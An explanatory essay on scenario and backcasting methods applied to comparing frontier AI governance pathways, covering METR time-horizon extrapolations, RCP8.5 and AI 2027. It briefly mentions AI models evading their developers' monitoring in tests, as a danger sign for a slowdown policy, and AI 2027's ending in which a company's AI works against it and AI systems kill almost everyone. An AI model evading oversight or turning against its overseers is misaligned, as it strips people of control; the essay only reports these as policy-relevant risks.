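# Comparing frontier AI governance pathways with base-case and normative scenarios

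## Scenarios, forecasts and governance pathways

A government that wants to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, has to choose between policies whose effects lie years ahead. It could leave developers largely alone, require them to slow down when certain warning signs appear, or join other states in stopping the work altogether. None of these policies has run its course, so nobody can say from experience which is best. Analysts can instead describe possible futures and compare them. One way is to describe what happens if present trends and policies continue, describe other futures that would be good to live in, and ask which decisions would lead to one rather than another.

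A governance pathway is a sequence of rules, institutions and decisions by which frontier AI could be governed over several years. For example, a pathway might consist of a licensing law, an inspectorate that opens two years later and a decision to tighten the licence conditions after an accident. A scenario is a coherent description of a future and of how the present leads to it. It also includes things that no legislator decides, such as how fast AI capabilities improve or whether the accident happens. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date by which someone can check it. A scenario can have a probability too, but it need not, and some of the people who shaped the scenario method refused to give one.

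### Kahn, Shell and the purposes of scenarios

Herman Kahn and his colleagues developed the first scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military, according to *The Field of Scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo). *Political-Military Scenarios* (DeWeerd, 1967) explains that defence planners mostly used the word for the political and military events that lead up to a crisis. Such scenarios gave war games a background and contingency planners a specific situation to plan for.

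Kahn then moved to the Hudson Institute, and with Anthony Wiener he extended the technique to whole societies in *The Year 2000* (1967). Alvin Toffler reprinted the book's passage on method in *The Futurists* (1972), and the same text appears in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. Kahn and Wiener wanted scenarios to both stimulate and discipline the imagination. An analyst who writes out a hypothetical sequence of events has to work through details he could skip in an abstract treatment, and he finds the branching points where a choice changes the course of events. They denied that a scenario is a predictive device. They wanted it to be plausible but warned against keeping to the most plausible or probable course, since history keeps producing events that most observers would have found implausible. They also conceded that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities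 they leave out, which is a serious limitation when a policy comparison rests on only three or four scenarios.

Shell turned to scenarios because its managers had begun to distrust forecasts. In 1965 the company introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed "more of the same", as Pierre Wack, who later directed the scenario work, recalled in *Scenarios* (1985). Wack's first experiment, at Shell's French subsidiary, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios were little help because each pointed to an obvious strategy and the strategies conflicted. Separating what was still open from what had in effect already happened proved more useful. Wack gave the example that anyone who knows heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges also knows that something extraordinary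 will happen at Benares about a week later.

Wack's team used this kind of reasoning to conclude in 1972 that the oil-exporting states would hold back production, since no exporter had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the proceeds. For managers who still believed in endless expansion, the team wrote more scenarios showing what would have to happen for them to be right. One of them, the "three-miracles" scenario, required large discoveries in every oil province at once, exporters willing to run down their reserves to suit consumers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. The oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973, two years earlier than the team had assumed. Even so, Wack judged that in the months after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. He concluded that he had to change how managers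 saw the world, and that a well-made document would not do this by itself. This is Wack's account of his own work, though his admission that so few centres acted on the scenarios suggests that it is candid.

*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) places Shell's scenario practice between two other approaches. American planners came to assign likelihoods to outcomes, while a French school around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel concentrated on what should happen. Shell's planners wanted scenarios to be plausible first of all, and they generally avoided preferring one to another; as Wilkinson and Kupers put it, "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell". Ranking governance pathways by how good their outcomes would be departs from this practice and is closer to the French school, whatever technique it uses.

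Kahn used "scenario" to mean a sequence of events that began in the present. According to Millett, in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, the corporate planners at General Electric and Shell changed the meaning to a set of alternative future states, regardless of the steps that led to them. Wack's own account doesn't fit this description well, because it reasons through what each exporter would do next. Some later definitions don't mention a path. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a US climate science report, defines a scenario as a description of potential future conditions that supports decisions under uncertainty. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) found that scholars were still repeating a 1991 complaint that few techniques in futures studies had caused so much confusion. The older meaning is more useful for AI governance because legislatures need specific steps to vote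 on, which a description of a good end state doesn't provide.

### Three questions and six types

In the 1960s the American Academy of Arts and Sciences convened a Commission on the Year 2000, whose discussions were published as *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). The commission wanted to sketch several futures because a single projection might be wrong, and because preoccupation with one might close off socially desirable paths. One member, the oceanographer Roger Revelle, used carbon dioxide to illustrate three ways of talking about the future. The first was to extend a trend. Carbon dioxide in the air was rising by about a quarter of a per cent a year, and if that continued, there would be about 25 per cent more of it in 2000 than in 1900. The second was to estimate the effect on the climate from causal relations. Scientists did not fully understand these, so Revelle gave a range, from a few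 tenths of a degree of warming to three or four degrees. The third was to ask what climate people wanted, perhaps the one they had, and look for countermeasures that would preserve it.

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) bases its typology on a similar division. It sorts scenario studies by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how a specific target can be reached. Each category contains two types, and Goeminne and Mutombo give the question for each type. The table lists these questions with an invented example from AI governance for each.

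| Category | Type | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | Spending on AI computing over the next two years, given its recent growth |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if some specified event occurs? | The same spending if a large chip exporter bans sales abroad, and if it does not |
| Exploratory | External | What can happen to factors outside the user's control? | Fast, slow or uneven growth in AI capabilities, as a small state would meet it |
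| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if the user acts in a certain way? | The effects of that state's licensing law under each kind of growth |
| Normative | Preserving | How can the user reach a target by adjusting the present situation? | Independent testing of every frontier model, through existing regulators |
| Normative | Transforming | How can the user reach a target when the prevailing structure blocks the necessary changes? | A verified worldwide limit on AI capabilities, through institutions that do not yet exist |

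Börjeson and colleagues count forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way, though they note that Kahn and Wiener would have rejected the usage. The choice of word matters little as long as readers can tell whether the writer claims that a future is likely.

Goeminne and Mutombo describe an external factor as one that the actor in question cannot control, so whether a factor is external depends on who is using the scenario. The rules that bind American AI developers are a matter of policy for the US government but an external factor for almost every other government. External scenarios leave out the user's own policies and provide settings in which to test them. Planners call a policy robust if it works in several such settings. Strategic scenarios include the user's policies and follow their consequences, which can differ considerably between settings. Both types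 resemble what-if scenarios, but they look further ahead and describe futures with deeper structural differences.

The base case is the scenario in which stated trends and policies continue, and it serves as the reference for comparison. It is a predictive scenario, either a forecast, if its author considers continuation the most likely development, or a what-if scenario, if the author claims only to show what follows if nobody changes course. A what-if scenario can be a good reference even if nobody expects it to come true. Wack thought that a "surprise-free" scenario rarely comes to pass, but he considered it essential to include one because managers recognised their own outlook in it. Readers easily mistake a what-if scenario for a forecast. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the computer study of population and resources for the Club of Rome, discredited the whole field when its projections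 appeared to fail. Goeminne and Mutombo think this was largely a misreading, because the model showed where the world was heading if no profound change occurred.

A normative scenario is chosen because it reaches a stated goal or realises stated values. In the typology it is preserving if existing institutions can deliver the goal and transforming if they cannot. Analysts usually build transforming scenarios by backcasting, which means working backwards from the desired future to the steps that would lead to it. Goeminne and Mutombo give such studies a horizon of 25 to 50 years, far longer than the several years of an AI governance pathway. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes analysts who compare a normative future with a base case by setting a rather implausible goal, such as world government or total arms control, against the present situation and its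 most likely extrapolation. The same text holds that extrapolating from the present and working from a goal could in principle lead to the same results if an analyst did both rigorously and in detail. Analysts seldom do, so the choice of approach influences the answer.

*An updated scenario typology* (Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) draws a simpler distinction between descriptive and normative scenarios. Descriptive scenarios explore possible futures and often go by names such as "baseline" or "reference". The paper acknowledges that every scenario reflects the values of the people who wrote it. A base case therefore reflects someone's choice of which trends to continue.

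### Three simplified pathways

Three invented pathways make it easier to see how the comparison works. They are far simpler than anything a government would adopt.

Under light regulation, developers decide what to build and when to release it. The law requires them to publish the results of safety tests and report serious incidents. Courts and existing regulators deal with harm after it occurs, but no authority can order a developer to stop.

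A conditional slowdown lets development continue until agreed danger signs appear, such as a model that evades its developers' monitoring in tests or gives a novice substantial help towards building a biological weapon. Developers must then slow down until they can show they have dealt with the problem. This pathway requires a list of signs set in advance, someone to measure them, and someone with the power to act on the results.

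Under an international halt, states agree by treaty that nobody may develop systems more capable than a stated limit. They inspect one another's large data centres and lift the limit only by joint decision.

Each of the three pathways becomes part of a scenario when an analyst adds the circumstances in which it runs. Combining the pathways with fast or slow technical progress gives six scenarios, and adding cooperative or hostile relations between the leading states gives twelve. An analyst who compares the halt in a cooperative world with light regulation in a hostile one has changed both the policy and the circumstances, and cannot tell how much of the difference in outcome comes from the policy. Analysts cannot always hold the circumstances fixed, however. The halt itself requires some cooperation, because states that distrust each other completely would never sign the treaty.

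The same pathway can also belong to different scenario types in the typology. Light regulation is part of the base case in a country that already regulates AI lightly, but it is also part of a normative scenario for someone who values rapid innovation most and asks how to secure it. The conditional slowdown belongs in a strategic scenario if the question is what it might lead to. It belongs in a normative one if the analyst started from a goal, such as ensuring that no developer trains a system it cannot control, and found that a slowdown would serve it. When the halt is the target, it will nearly always need a transforming scenario, because the institutions needed to verify it do not exist.

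Published studies combine the scenario types in different ways. Börjeson and colleagues allow for several types within one study, and Goeminne and Mutombo expect most actual scenarios to be hybrids, citing the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which have predictive, exploratory and normative elements. There is also no standard procedure for building scenarios. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) counts more than two dozen techniques and calls it unfortunate that most practitioners know only one, the matrix that crosses two uncertainties to make four scenarios. The article credits Wack with creating it at Shell. Wilkinson and Kupers reply that the matrix was never core to Shell's practice and became famous because Peter Schwartz, a former head of the scenario team, promoted it as a consultant. Wack's French experiment did have this form, but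 he described it as a failure. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeat another writer's verdict of "methodological chaos" and do not expect the chaos to end soon. Writers on AI are equally free to mix types and methods. *AI 2027*, a narrative of very rapid AI progress from 2025, combines its writers' forecast with a branching point that leads to two endings, so readers have to treat the forecast and the endings as different kinds of claim.

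## The base case: what it means for trends to continue

A base case, or baseline, can mean at least four things: the most likely future, the extrapolation of past trends, the continuation of current policy, or a future without surprises. *AI 2027* opens as a forecast, which a reader could take for a base case. An analyst could also use the term for an extended graph of AI capabilities, or for a scenario in which no government passes another law. The four meanings may look much the same in a field that changes slowly, but they differ in frontier AI because fast progress gives governments and companies reasons to change their policies, and the new policies then affect progress.

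### Four kinds of baseline

Calling a future the most likely is a claim about probability, but a weaker one than it sounds. An analyst who divides the possibilities into twenty futures may give the most likely one a one in ten chance, and so expect it not to happen. Which future is most likely also depends heavily on definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

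A person can extrapolate a trend without believing the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, extrapolated trends to assess OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found that further development over the following six months would pose low risk if the trends held, but it could not rule out a break in them.

A current-policy baseline holds the rules fixed and lets everything else develop. For example, the reference scenario in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* for 2008 assumed that governments would adopt no new policies after the middle of that year. A baseline for AI is harder to specify because the analyst has to decide whether current policy includes laws that have passed but not yet taken effect, and whether it includes companies' voluntary promises.

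The fourth kind is Kahn and Wiener's "surprise-free" projection, which depends on whose expectations the author has in mind. In November 2026 METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi was not surprised by this, but he was surprised that METR's own researchers had expected no substantial acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) A surprise-free projection based on his expectations would therefore have included the speedup, while one based on theirs would not.

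Scenario writers do not keep these meanings separate. Future Fabulators' online guide to scenario methods reproduces a list that puts trend extrapolation in a "baseline/expected" class with the Manoa approach, which aims at surprising futures as different from the present as possible. The guide also describes the futurist James Dator's four generic futures, including "Continue", which asks how the present system could go on as it is. If AI capabilities kept rising so steeply that machines took over most research within a few years, Dator's "Transform" would be a better label than "Continue", because the present system would not have lasted even though the trend had continued.

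Trends and policies can also be incompatible. Suppose that AI progress depends on ever larger data centres, and that planning law prevents power companies from connecting them quickly enough. The trend can then continue only if the law changes, so an analyst who extends the trend is assuming a reform, even if she doesn't say so. Or suppose that a law makes developers slow down once a model can help a novice build a biological weapon. If capabilities keep rising, they will eventually trigger the slowdown, and the policy will end the trend. In both cases, present trends and policies cannot all continue, so the analyst has to choose which to hold fixed and work out what happens to the other.

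### Extending METR's time horizon

The trend that writers on AI extend most often is METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each system:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

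Here p is the probability that the system completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. This horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, not how long they take the AI system, which is usually much faster.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. METR also gave three doubling times, each from a fit with a different start date. The horizon after 730 days is 320 × 2^(730/d) minutes, where d is the doubling time in days. The table shows the result for each doubling time.

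| Start of the fitted trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 730 days | Horizon in November 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 | about 70 hours | under 2 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.6 | about 255 hours | about 6 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 8.2 | about 1,610 hours | about 40 |

All three rows show what happens if the trend continues. The jobs that a system completes half the time would take a contractor less than two weeks in the first row and most of a year in the last. METR's interval for the starting value, from 170 to 729 minutes, spans a factor of about four, while the choice of starting year changes the result by a factor of 23.

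The choice of trend matters for any policy that depends on a threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers for reassessing their plans, such as an AI system that can complete multiweek software projects on its own. If a 50% horizon of 80 hours meets this trigger, the fastest trend reaches it in early November 2026, the middle one in April 2027 and the slowest at the start of 2028. An inspectorate that opens in 2027 would therefore start after the trigger on the fastest trend but before it on the slowest.

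The fastest trend, measured since 2024, has the weakest support. METR gave no interval for its doubling time. For the trend since 2023, it gave an interval of 107 to 161 days, which turns the middle result of 255 hours into a range of about 124 to 604. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, which leads from the same starting point to about 556 hours instead of 1,610. So METR's revision of its test, in which most of the change came from the tasks themselves and from random variation, nearly tripled the forecast. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

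In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems and let a task's difficulty vary freely with the time it takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The post-2023 trend starts with versions of GPT-4 that had horizons of about three and a half minutes, so it includes this easier range. Its doubling time may therefore be too short to use for horizons beyond 30 minutes.

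METR (2026) also reported in March that its own statistical procedure had mistakenly penalised steep curves. This made the fitted curves too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to reduce those of weak ones. The correction of 3 March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20 per cent, the three results would fall to about 56, 204 and 1,290 hours at the old doubling times. The doubling times should also lengthen a little, because the correction lowers the later end of the trend more than the earlier end.

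Other defensible choices change the numbers further. Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the public ones. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve. There are only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. All three results in the table are far above that limit. Even the slowest trend would have crossed it by October 2026, so after less than a year the January test could no longer show which of the three was right.

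Early results didn't settle the matter either. When Opus 4.6 appeared, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the three trends implied horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three. Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR that year, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. She used the extrapolation as one input to a judgement of what was likely. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised the figure in case progress had accelerated. By March she considered 24 hours much too conservative.

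*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An analyst who extrapolates the time-horizon trend is therefore projecting performance on tasks that a program can mark. Time horizons can be very different in other domains. METR (2026) had already found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

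In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a stronger conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. By his calculation, AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that this task length grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. METR's tasks suit people who are new to a project, and experts who know the work may finish up to ten times faster. This could explain part of the gap in task length, but not the slower growth. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards, in the AI systems' favour, to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His evidence counts against reading METR's line as a forecast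 of useful research work, but the line may still correctly describe progress on well-specified tasks.

### A base case written as a story

*AI 2027* turns trends like these into a narrative. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, not recommending the events they described. They began with the present, asked repeatedly what would happen next, and arrived at AI systems that automate AI research during 2027. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for such systems, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so the story described a single likely course within a wide distribution.

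The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a fictional American company has evidence that its newest AI system is working against it. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending, the committee continues the race with China, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it slows down, replaces the system with safer ones and keeps control, although a small group ends up with enormous power. The writers finished the race ending first, following what they thought would happen, then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The race ending is therefore closer to a base case, while the slowdown is partly a normative scenario.

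Both endings of *AI 2027* assume that policy changes. Throughout the story, the American government responds to AI progress by tightening security and taking part in the company's decisions. This makes the scenario more realistic as a forecast but less convenient for comparing policies, because an analyst who wants to know what a new law would add has to separate its effects from those of the measures already in the story.

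Because the story has dates and numbers, its writers could check it. They concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, and in July 2026 they put the figure at "more like 75%". If progress ran at 65 per cent of the predicted pace throughout, the world would reach the story's branching point, set 30 months after publication, in early 2029. At 75 per cent, it would get there in August 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, whereas the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. The writers were also assessing their own predictions, though a result well below 100 per cent does not favour them.

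By November 2026 observers disagreed on whether the world was behind or ahead of *AI 2027*. METR reported the doubled pace after spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the speed of a year earlier. thezvi read this as several months ahead of the scenario. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo says that the intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements driven by AI itself, seems to be coming in 2027 "after all". Naam, however, puts the original scenario's estimate of task length at more than 100 times what AI can do in real research work.

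These verdicts concern different quantities, so they can't all be compared with the 75 per cent figure. METR measured the speed of improvement on well-specified tests, while Naam measured the length of tasks in daily use. METR's evidence is also hard for outsiders to judge. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, a base case in which the acceleration continues must also assume that investors keep putting in more money.

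Forecasters usually know how uncertain they are, but their readers may forget this. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, shared the alarm about 2027 but worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence that year as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". (Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task; *AI 2040*, a later study, has it arrive in 2030 by default.) He put the chance of an AI system that could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under a half. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided that nobody acted to slow progress. The second estimate, unlike the first, is conditional on unchanged policy.

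### The policy baseline moves too

An analyst who holds policy fixed has to specify the date at which it is fixed. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards failed to keep up. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

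A base case written in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 appeared, could hold both the capability trend and Anthropic's pledge fixed only if safeguards improved fast enough. Otherwise, the pledge required Anthropic to stop, which would have ended its part of the trend. After February, the trend could continue at Anthropic whether or not the safeguards were adequate. The policy baseline had become more permissive without any action by legislators. A comparison that used the old baseline would underestimate what a legal duty to pause would add, because it would assume that Anthropic would voluntarily do what the law was meant to require.

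The example also shows that a base case needs more than a list of current laws. Mother Jones describes outside auditing in November 2026 as mostly left to companies' discretion, while legal requirements slowly take shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. An analyst who counted only the laws in force that month would have left out most of the checks that existed. It would also have been wrong to treat every commitment as permanent, since the pledge did not last.

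Some policies set requirements that change with capabilities. Rodriguez describes a threshold Anthropic has set for itself, when AI doubles the pace of its research so that it makes two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its AI development. In August 2026 the company said it did not believe it had reached this threshold. METR's best estimate for October was that the pace had doubled. Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, read the report and the policy together and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy's text didn't change between August and November, but its requirements depended on a measurement of the speedup, whose plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times.

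### How RCP8.5 became business as usual

Climate researchers have argued at length about a base case that readers understood differently from its authors. RCP8.5 is one of four pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used in its Fifth Assessment Report of 2013 and 2014. The number is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would trap in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times. The pathway's developers chose it to represent the high end of the no-climate-policy scenarios available at the time. The panel's report placed scenarios without additional efforts to limit emissions between RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. Many scientific papers and news stories then presented RCP8.5 alone as "business as usual".

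Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit in a 2020 *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading*. They objected that researchers, policymakers and journalists were presenting an unlikely, high-risk future as the probable result of doing nothing new, though they had no objection to studying it as an extreme case. RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, although global coal use had probably already peaked. It led to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, while they expected about 3°C from the policies then in place. They also argued that the exaggeration could harm climate policy by making emissions cuts look harder than they are and encouraging defeatism.

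Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They pointed out that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of RCP8.5, and argued that it was also the best match for current and stated policies up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the agreement depended on high emissions from land use, while fossil fuel emissions were falling below the pathway. Schwalm and his colleagues maintained that cumulative emissions were the relevant measure for planning over the next few decades. Other researchers defended high-emission pathways by arguing that thawing permafrost and similar feedbacks could add greenhouse gases that the standard projections leave out.

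Some of the disagreement was about which years mattered. A pathway can be useful for assessing flood risk in 2050 and still describe an improbable energy system in 2100. The match up to 2020 gave little support to the pathway's later years, because the pathways had barely separated by then. The same is true of the METR trends, which differed by only two or three hours when Opus 4.6 appeared. The feedbacks are a reason to study severe warming, but they do not make a fivefold increase in coal use any more likely. By 2026 the researchers preparing scenarios for the next generation of climate models had concluded that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 were no longer plausible. They attributed this to cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions.

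Hausfather and Peters were right about the "business as usual" label, and their criticism applies to AI. A no-policy scenario stops being a current-policy scenario as soon as governments adopt policies, yet RCP8.5 kept the label for years after they did. An extreme base case also makes every alternative look more valuable, because analysts measure a policy's benefit against it. If someone called the 88.6-day doubling time business as usual, a treaty that held AI systems to 70-hour tasks would seem to prevent an enormous change. The same treaty would prevent almost nothing before November 2027 if the base case were the 196.5-day trend.

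### What a usable base case states

A base case should begin with a start date and the data available on that date. The same model gives different results with METR's January 2026 table than with its March correction, and a reader who has only the final number cannot tell which the author used.

The author should next list the trends they assume will continue, giving each one's measure, its rate and the period the rate is based on. "The 50% time horizon on METR's January tasks keeps doubling every 130.8 days, as it has since 2023" is specific enough to fit only one row of the table above, while "AI capabilities keep improving" fits every row. If a trend depends on something else continuing, such as growth in spending, the author should name that too.

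The author should also list the laws and company commitments that stay in force, say whether announced measures count, and explain what happens when a rising capability reaches a threshold set by one of those laws or commitments. If a trend and a policy cannot both continue, the author must say which one does.

The last item is a probability, or a statement that the author offers none because the base case is only a what-if scenario. The probability should cover a range, since no exact path has a meaningful probability, and the author should estimate the policies and the trend separately. Sarma and colleagues note that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because they cannot see from a bare probability how their own choices would change it, and they recommend conditional questions instead. Suppose an analyst gives a 60 per cent chance that the listed policies survive until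 November 2027 and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance that the horizon will then be between 124 and 604 hours. Her base case has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. A legislator considering changing one of those policies needs the 50 per cent figure, because it describes what to expect if he leaves them alone.

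## Normative alternatives and the setting aside of feasibility

A base case shows where a set of trends and policies leads, whether or not that outcome is desirable. To compare governance pathways, an analyst also needs at least one normative scenario, a future worth aiming for. Extending a trend will not produce such a scenario if people are worried about the trend itself. Holmberg and Robert (2000), in *Backcasting*, recommend starting from the goal especially when "present trends are part of the problems", which is the position of anyone who thinks the race between AI developers is dangerous.

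According to Kok (2011), exploratory scenarios and backcasts differ mainly in vantage point and in their use of norms. Goeminne and Mutombo note that people who study probable and possible futures often disagree with those who study preferred ones. In a typical dispute, a critic objects that the preferred future will never happen, and its author answers that the scenario was about desirability, not feasibility. Whether this is a good answer depends on what "feasible" means and what the study is for.

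### Backcasting step by step

The Canadian energy analyst John Robinson coined the word "backcasting" in 1982 and credited Amory Lovins's work on energy policy in the 1970s. In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed the method for changes 20 to 100 years ahead, mainly for national environment and development problems. Most versions follow five basic steps: state a goal, describe a future that meets it, work back to the present, check that the parts fit together, and name the first actions.

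A usable goal has a date and a test of success. A hypothetical goal is that by 2036 no developer in any country releases a frontier model until independent inspectors have tested it for dangerous capabilities. "Safe AI by 2036" is too vague, because people who agree on the phrase may want different things. A facilitator writing for the Association of Professional Futurists complains that groups who try backcasting disagree on what success means and use the same words for different things.

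The description of 2036 has to cover who inspects, what powers they have and who pays them. In this example, every country with a frontier developer has an inspectorate, each inspectorate accepts the others' results, and a developer whose model fails inspection must fix it before release. The same facilitator warns against describing an end state as if it had always existed. Some people will have lost money or power when the inspectorates were set up, and a description that omits them gives no reason to think the arrangement would last.

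The analyst then works backwards, asking at each point what must already be in place. Before the inspectorates can accept each other's results in 2036, they need to have run the same tests on the same models and got matching results, say by 2033. For that, each needs a legal right to examine unreleased models by 2030, which requires trained inspectors and a draft law by 2028. People tend to skip steps here. The facilitator's example is a group that conspires in a beer hall one year and seizes power the next. A comparable leap in an AI plan would be a single line in which the United States and China sign a treaty.

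Part of the consistency check is arithmetic. Suppose six developers each release four models a year and a team of inspectors needs eight weeks to test each model. The 24 tests take 192 team-weeks, so four teams working 48 weeks a year can do them. If faster progress leads each developer to release a model every month, there are 72 tests a year, which require 12 teams. A plan that assumes this faster pace but funds only four teams is inconsistent.

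Working backwards can identify the steps an outcome requires, but only a forward check can test whether those steps would plausibly lead to it. A legal right to examine models may be necessary for mutual recognition, for example, but governments could hold that right for decades without trusting each other's results. To address this problem, the futurist Andy Hines and his colleagues worked back from scenarios for 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035, forecast forward again from 2035 to 2060, and compared the two versions of 2060 for plausibility. They wrote no 2035 version of their baseline because they expected it to have degraded by then. An analyst comparing governance pathways does need that version, because each alternative must be compared with a reference for the same year.

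The last step is to name actions that somebody can take now. For example, a legislature could fund ten inspectors next year, and its government could invite one foreign counterpart to test the same model. If nobody can take the first action on the list today, the analyst has not yet worked back to the present.

Within a single country, the testing goal might need only a preserving scenario, in which an existing product-safety regulator adds a new team. The worldwide version needs a transforming scenario, because no existing institution lets Chinese inspectors delay an American release. In *Imagining sustainability*, Sondeijker, Geurts and colleagues discuss transforming scenarios for "transition management", a Dutch approach to steering long-term changes such as the move to sustainable energy. They want planners to develop several scenarios, to avoid committing to one too early, and then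 derive practical experiments from them. Analysts have more direct evidence for preserving scenarios, because they can look up how long existing regulators took to hire staff or win access to company records. For an institution that does not exist, they have only analogies.

### Two pathways from the Foresight Institute

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, 2025) describes two futures that run to 2035. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technology, considers them desirable and realistic. Its *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

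In the Tool AI pathway, people scale up powerful systems with little autonomy and often a narrow scope. The idea is that these tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) without the risks of building it. Humans still make the decisions. National and regional funds own shares in AI infrastructure and robot fleets and pay dividends to citizens.

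The other pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Here progress comes from many local groups, which prioritise technologies that protect people. Communities run solar and battery systems that earn money from the electricity grid and keep working when it fails. Scientists divide their time between universities, open-source projects and commercial work. Petrini and Erkers also include drawbacks. Rich communities can afford several days of backup power, while poorer ones remain exposed.

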